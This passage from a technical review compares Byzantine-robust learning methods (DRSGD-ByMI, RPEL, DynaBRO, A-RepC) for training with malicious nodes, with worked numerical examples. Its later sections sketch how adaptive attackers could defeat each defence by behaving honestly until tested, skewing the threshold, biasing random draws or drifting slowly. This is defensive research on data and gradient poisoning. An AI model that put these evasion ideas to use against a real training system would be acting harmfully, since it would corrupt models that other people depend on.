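*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes DRSGD-ByMI, a method in which each node tests its neighbours once, cuts the links from those that fail, and then trains by ordinary averaging.

1. The nodes first train with an existing robust rule until their models are similar.
2. Each node splits some data it has kept aside into two halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both gradients to its neighbours.
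3. Node i calculates a robust mean ĝ of the first gradients and gives neighbour j the score S_ij = (first gradient − ĝ) · (second gradient − ĝ).
4. It chooses the smallest threshold r for which the number of scores at or below −r is at most 20% of the number at or above r. It then rejects every neighbour that scores r or more.

An honest neighbour's two gradients differ from the mean by independent random errors, so its score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bad data shift both gradients the same way, which makes the score large and positive. The number of very negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many honest neighbours have positive scores that are just as large.

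Suppose six honest neighbours score −6, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4, and five attackers score 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. When r is just above 2, one score is below −r and six are above r, a ratio of 17%. The node rejects all five attackers and one honest neighbour.

Cutting links makes the column sums unequal, which gives some nodes more weight in the average than others. To correct this, each node also estimates its long-run share of the average and divides its gradient by that share. If the test finds every attacker and the honest nodes remain connected, the remaining error shrinks to zero, as it does without attackers.

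The method assumes that honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, and that attackers are a minority whose gradients differ clearly from honest ones. Of the three rules that Zhang and colleagues used in the first stage, IOS and UBAR need an estimate of the number of attacking neighbours, but BALANCE does not.

The method was tested on a network of 150 nodes, 20% of them malicious, with a 50% chance of a link between any two nodes. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits, first with the robust rule alone and then with identification.

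| Attack | UBAR | IOS | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 93.3% → 97.2% | 95.2% → 97.4% | 86.5% → 97.1% |
| Noisy, shifted gradients | 93.3% → 97.4% | 76.3% → 96.9% | 97.3% → 97.3% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 93.0% → 97.6% | 10.9% → 97.4% | 97.2% → 97.3% |

The nodes found all their attacking neighbours in all of these tests. Between 4% and 40% of the nodes they rejected were honest, and this share exceeded the 20% target in two of the nine cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of UBAR and IOS to those methods' need for an exact count of attackers, so part of the gain comes from not having to guess that number.

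A single missed attacker may be enough to ruin training. With 10% attackers and inner-product manipulation, 99.9% of honest nodes found all their attacking neighbours after a first stage with IOS, yet average accuracy was only 78.8%. With 135 honest nodes and five runs, 99.9% means that about one node in one run missed an attacker. The average would be 78.8% if four runs reached 96% and one reached only 10%. One run could be expected to fail like this if nodes used only plain averaging once the attacker had been missed.

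Attackers can also manipulate the threshold. The theory assumes that both of an attacker's gradients come from the same bad data, but a Byzantine attacker can send anything. In the example, suppose one of the five attackers shifts its gradients in opposite directions and scores −100. The ratio would then never fall to 20% for any r below 100, so the node would reject nobody, including the other four attackers. None of the three attacks in the experiments tries this.

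### Random neighbours

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) presents RPEL, a method in which each honest node requests models from s randomly chosen nodes in every round. The node combines them with its own model using a robust rule that allows for b̂ attackers. Attackers can't gain from a good position in the network, because there are no fixed positions. They also can't send models to nodes that haven't asked for them. RPEL requires that any node can contact any other.

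#### The chance of a bad sample

Suppose b of the n nodes are attackers. A node draws s of the other n − 1 nodes, and the chance that exactly k of them are attackers is

P(k) = C(b, k) × C(n − 1 − b, s − k) / C(n − 1, s),

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. Adding up P(k) for every k above b̂ gives the chance that one sample contains too many attackers. With h honest nodes and T rounds there are hT samples, so the chance that any of them is bad is at most hT times as large.

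Take 100 nodes, ten of them attackers, with s = 15 and 200 rounds. A sample contains 1.5 attackers on average. The chance of eight or more is

P(8) + P(9) + P(10) ≈ 0.0000015,

or about 1.5 in a million. The 90 honest nodes draw 18,000 samples, so the chance that any sample contains eight or more attackers is at most 2.6%. A node can therefore set b̂ = 7 among the 16 models it combines, including its own. Setting b̂ = 6 would be too low in about half of all training runs.

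The calculation still needs a limit on b. If there were 20 attackers instead of 10, the 80 honest nodes would draw 16,000 samples, and about 31 of these would contain eight or more attackers.

Random sampling also doesn't solve the problem of overestimating the number of attackers. A typical sample contains one or two attackers, but the rule must always allow for seven. With one attacker present, the lower bound on κ is 7/8, compared with 1/14 if the node knew the true number.

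The advantage is greatest in large networks, because s has to grow only with the logarithm of n. In simulated draws for 100,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious, 30 neighbours were enough to keep an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds. The proven formula is much stricter and requires more than 400 neighbours for a 95% chance of success in the 100-node example, so El Mrini and colleagues choose s by simulating the draws.

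#### Experiments

The attackers could see which honest models a node had received and send it a tailored message. Their attacks were sign flipping, inner-product manipulation and A Little Is Enough. The honest nodes used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean.

RPEL reached very high accuracy on handwritten digits in the 100-node example and with six attackers among 30 nodes. On CIFAR-10, with three attackers among 20 nodes, it reached close to 75% with six neighbours, about the same as when every node contacted all the others. El Mrini and colleagues compared it with CS+, a clipping rule and trimming by weight on fixed random networks with the same number of exchanges. RPEL was more robust, especially with few neighbours, and its worst-performing honest node did better than theirs.

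The convergence theorem does not cover the 100-node experiment, so good results there are only experimental evidence. The theorem requires κ + 1/9 to be below 1/6, because each sample of 16 models is guaranteed to contain at least nine honest ones. But κ is at least 3.5 when seven of the 16 may come from attackers, according to the lower bound from Chen and colleagues.

### Adapting during training

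A defence needs some memory to stop small, persistent pushes, but attackers that take turns can exploit a long memory, as an earlier section described. DynaBRO, the method proposed in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, instead has clients compute more gradients in some rounds than in others. It covers training with a server, where all clients draw data from the same distribution and fewer than half are malicious.

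In each round, the server draws a level J, which equals j with probability 1/2^j. Each client computes 2^J gradients. Let G_N be the server's robust combination of the clients' averages over N gradients each. The server uses

g = G_1 + 2^J (G_(2^J) − G_(2^(J−1))).

Averaged over the draw, the factor 2^J cancels the probability 1/2^J. With levels up to 10, this leaves

G_1 + (G_2 − G_1) + (G_4 − G_2) + … + (G_1024 − G_512) = G_1024.

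The expected result is the same as if every client had computed 1,024 gradients, which leaves little random variation for attackers to hide in. Each client actually computes only about ten gradients per round.

An attacker that changes its behaviour during a round could exploit the multiplication by 2^J. A filter therefore drops the correction and uses G_1 alone if the two combined gradients differ by more than noise from honest workers would cause. Changes between rounds do no extra harm, and with a fixed learning rate DynaBRO can also withstand changes within roughly √T of T rounds without converging more slowly, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

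The version that doesn't need the attackers' share sets the learning rate to a constant divided by the square root of the sum of all squared update lengths so far, so large updates make later steps smaller. The aggregation rule picks a gradient that has more than half of all the gradients close to it, then averages the gradients within a set distance of it. That distance depends on an upper bound on the honest gradients' noise, which the designer has to know instead of the number of attackers.

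The main experiments compared DynaBRO with momentum, which averages each client's recent gradients. All methods computed the same total number of gradients. On handwritten digits, eight of 17 clients were malicious, and a new random set replaced them every 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable throughout. Momentum with a memory of about 100 rounds failed even when the attackers changed only every 100 rounds.

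In tests on CIFAR-10, clients turned malicious at random for 10 or 50 rounds, with up to 18 of 25 malicious at once. Momentum did slightly better when attackers were few, and DynaBRO did much better when they were more common. These experiments used a simpler version of DynaBRO without the filter, combined with a trimmed mean or a median. They are good evidence that DynaBRO copes with changing attackers, but they did not test the aggregation rule designed for an unknown attacker share.

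#### Learning rates for individual nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*, adapt each node's learning rate in a network without a server. The nodes first train normally to get a rough model. Each then measures its own gradient at that model, and nodes with large gradients use a lower learning rate when training restarts. A node with bad data ends up mainly passing on what it receives from others, so the honest nodes don't have to form a connected network by themselves.

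The method does not require the number of bad nodes to be known, but they must be a minority. It also assumes that every node follows the protocol and only the data are bad. A malicious node could ignore the reduced learning rate, so the method suits wrong labels better than Byzantine attackers.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

#### Behaving well at first

A-RepC withstood attackers that misbehaved only every tenth round. A long record of good behaviour should not help an attacker much, because its losses cannot fall below zero and so its weight cannot exceed that of an honest neighbour with a perfect record. Nodes also update the record before they average. For example, four honest nodes and one attacker might all be neighbours, with the settings from the Wi-Fi test. If all five have agreed until now, a sudden false message can move each honest node by at most about 3 in that round.

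DRSGD-ByMI has a more serious weakness because it tests neighbours only once. An attacker that behaves honestly until after the test would pass, and the method would then include it in plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeated tests would solve this.

RPEL keeps no record of other nodes, so an attacker gains nothing by behaving well. Its calculation also allows the set of attackers to change between rounds, as long as there are never more than b. DynaBRO's tests varied which nodes were attackers, but the changes were random or regular, not timed to do the most harm.

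#### Biasing the random draws

RPEL's calculation assumes uniform draws, and its experiments did not test biased ones. An attacker could bias the draws by creating fake identities or by controlling the list from which nodes draw. If this made the ten attackers in the 100-node example appear in samples as often as 20 normally would, about 35 of the 18,000 samples would contain eight or more attackers.

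DynaBRO needs to keep a different random draw, J, secret from the attackers. The terms in its sum cancel only if the attackers' effect on a given G_N is the same on average whether the server adds or subtracts it. Attackers that knew J in advance could push G_N one way when the server adds it and the other way when the server subtracts it, so their errors would accumulate. The server could prevent this by requesting gradients one at a time and not revealing J until the last one arrives.

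#### Staying within normal variation

RPEL did well against the A Little Is Enough attack, which is designed to stay close to the honest models. In tests of DRSGD-ByMI on artificial data, nodes missed more attackers when the attackers' models were similar to the honest ones.

Huang and colleagues did not test A-RepC against an attacker that always stays slightly ahead of the honest nodes. Suppose the honest nodes in the five-node example all hold the same value and the attacker always sends a value 2.8 higher. The attacker's record settles at a level that still gives it a weight of 1/8, so it moves every honest node by 0.3 × 1/8 × 2.8, or about 0.1, in each round. After 1,000 rounds they would have moved by about 100, half the range of the starting values in the Wi-Fi test. The honest nodes would hold identical values throughout, so a guarantee that limits only their disagreement would not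 rule out this drift.
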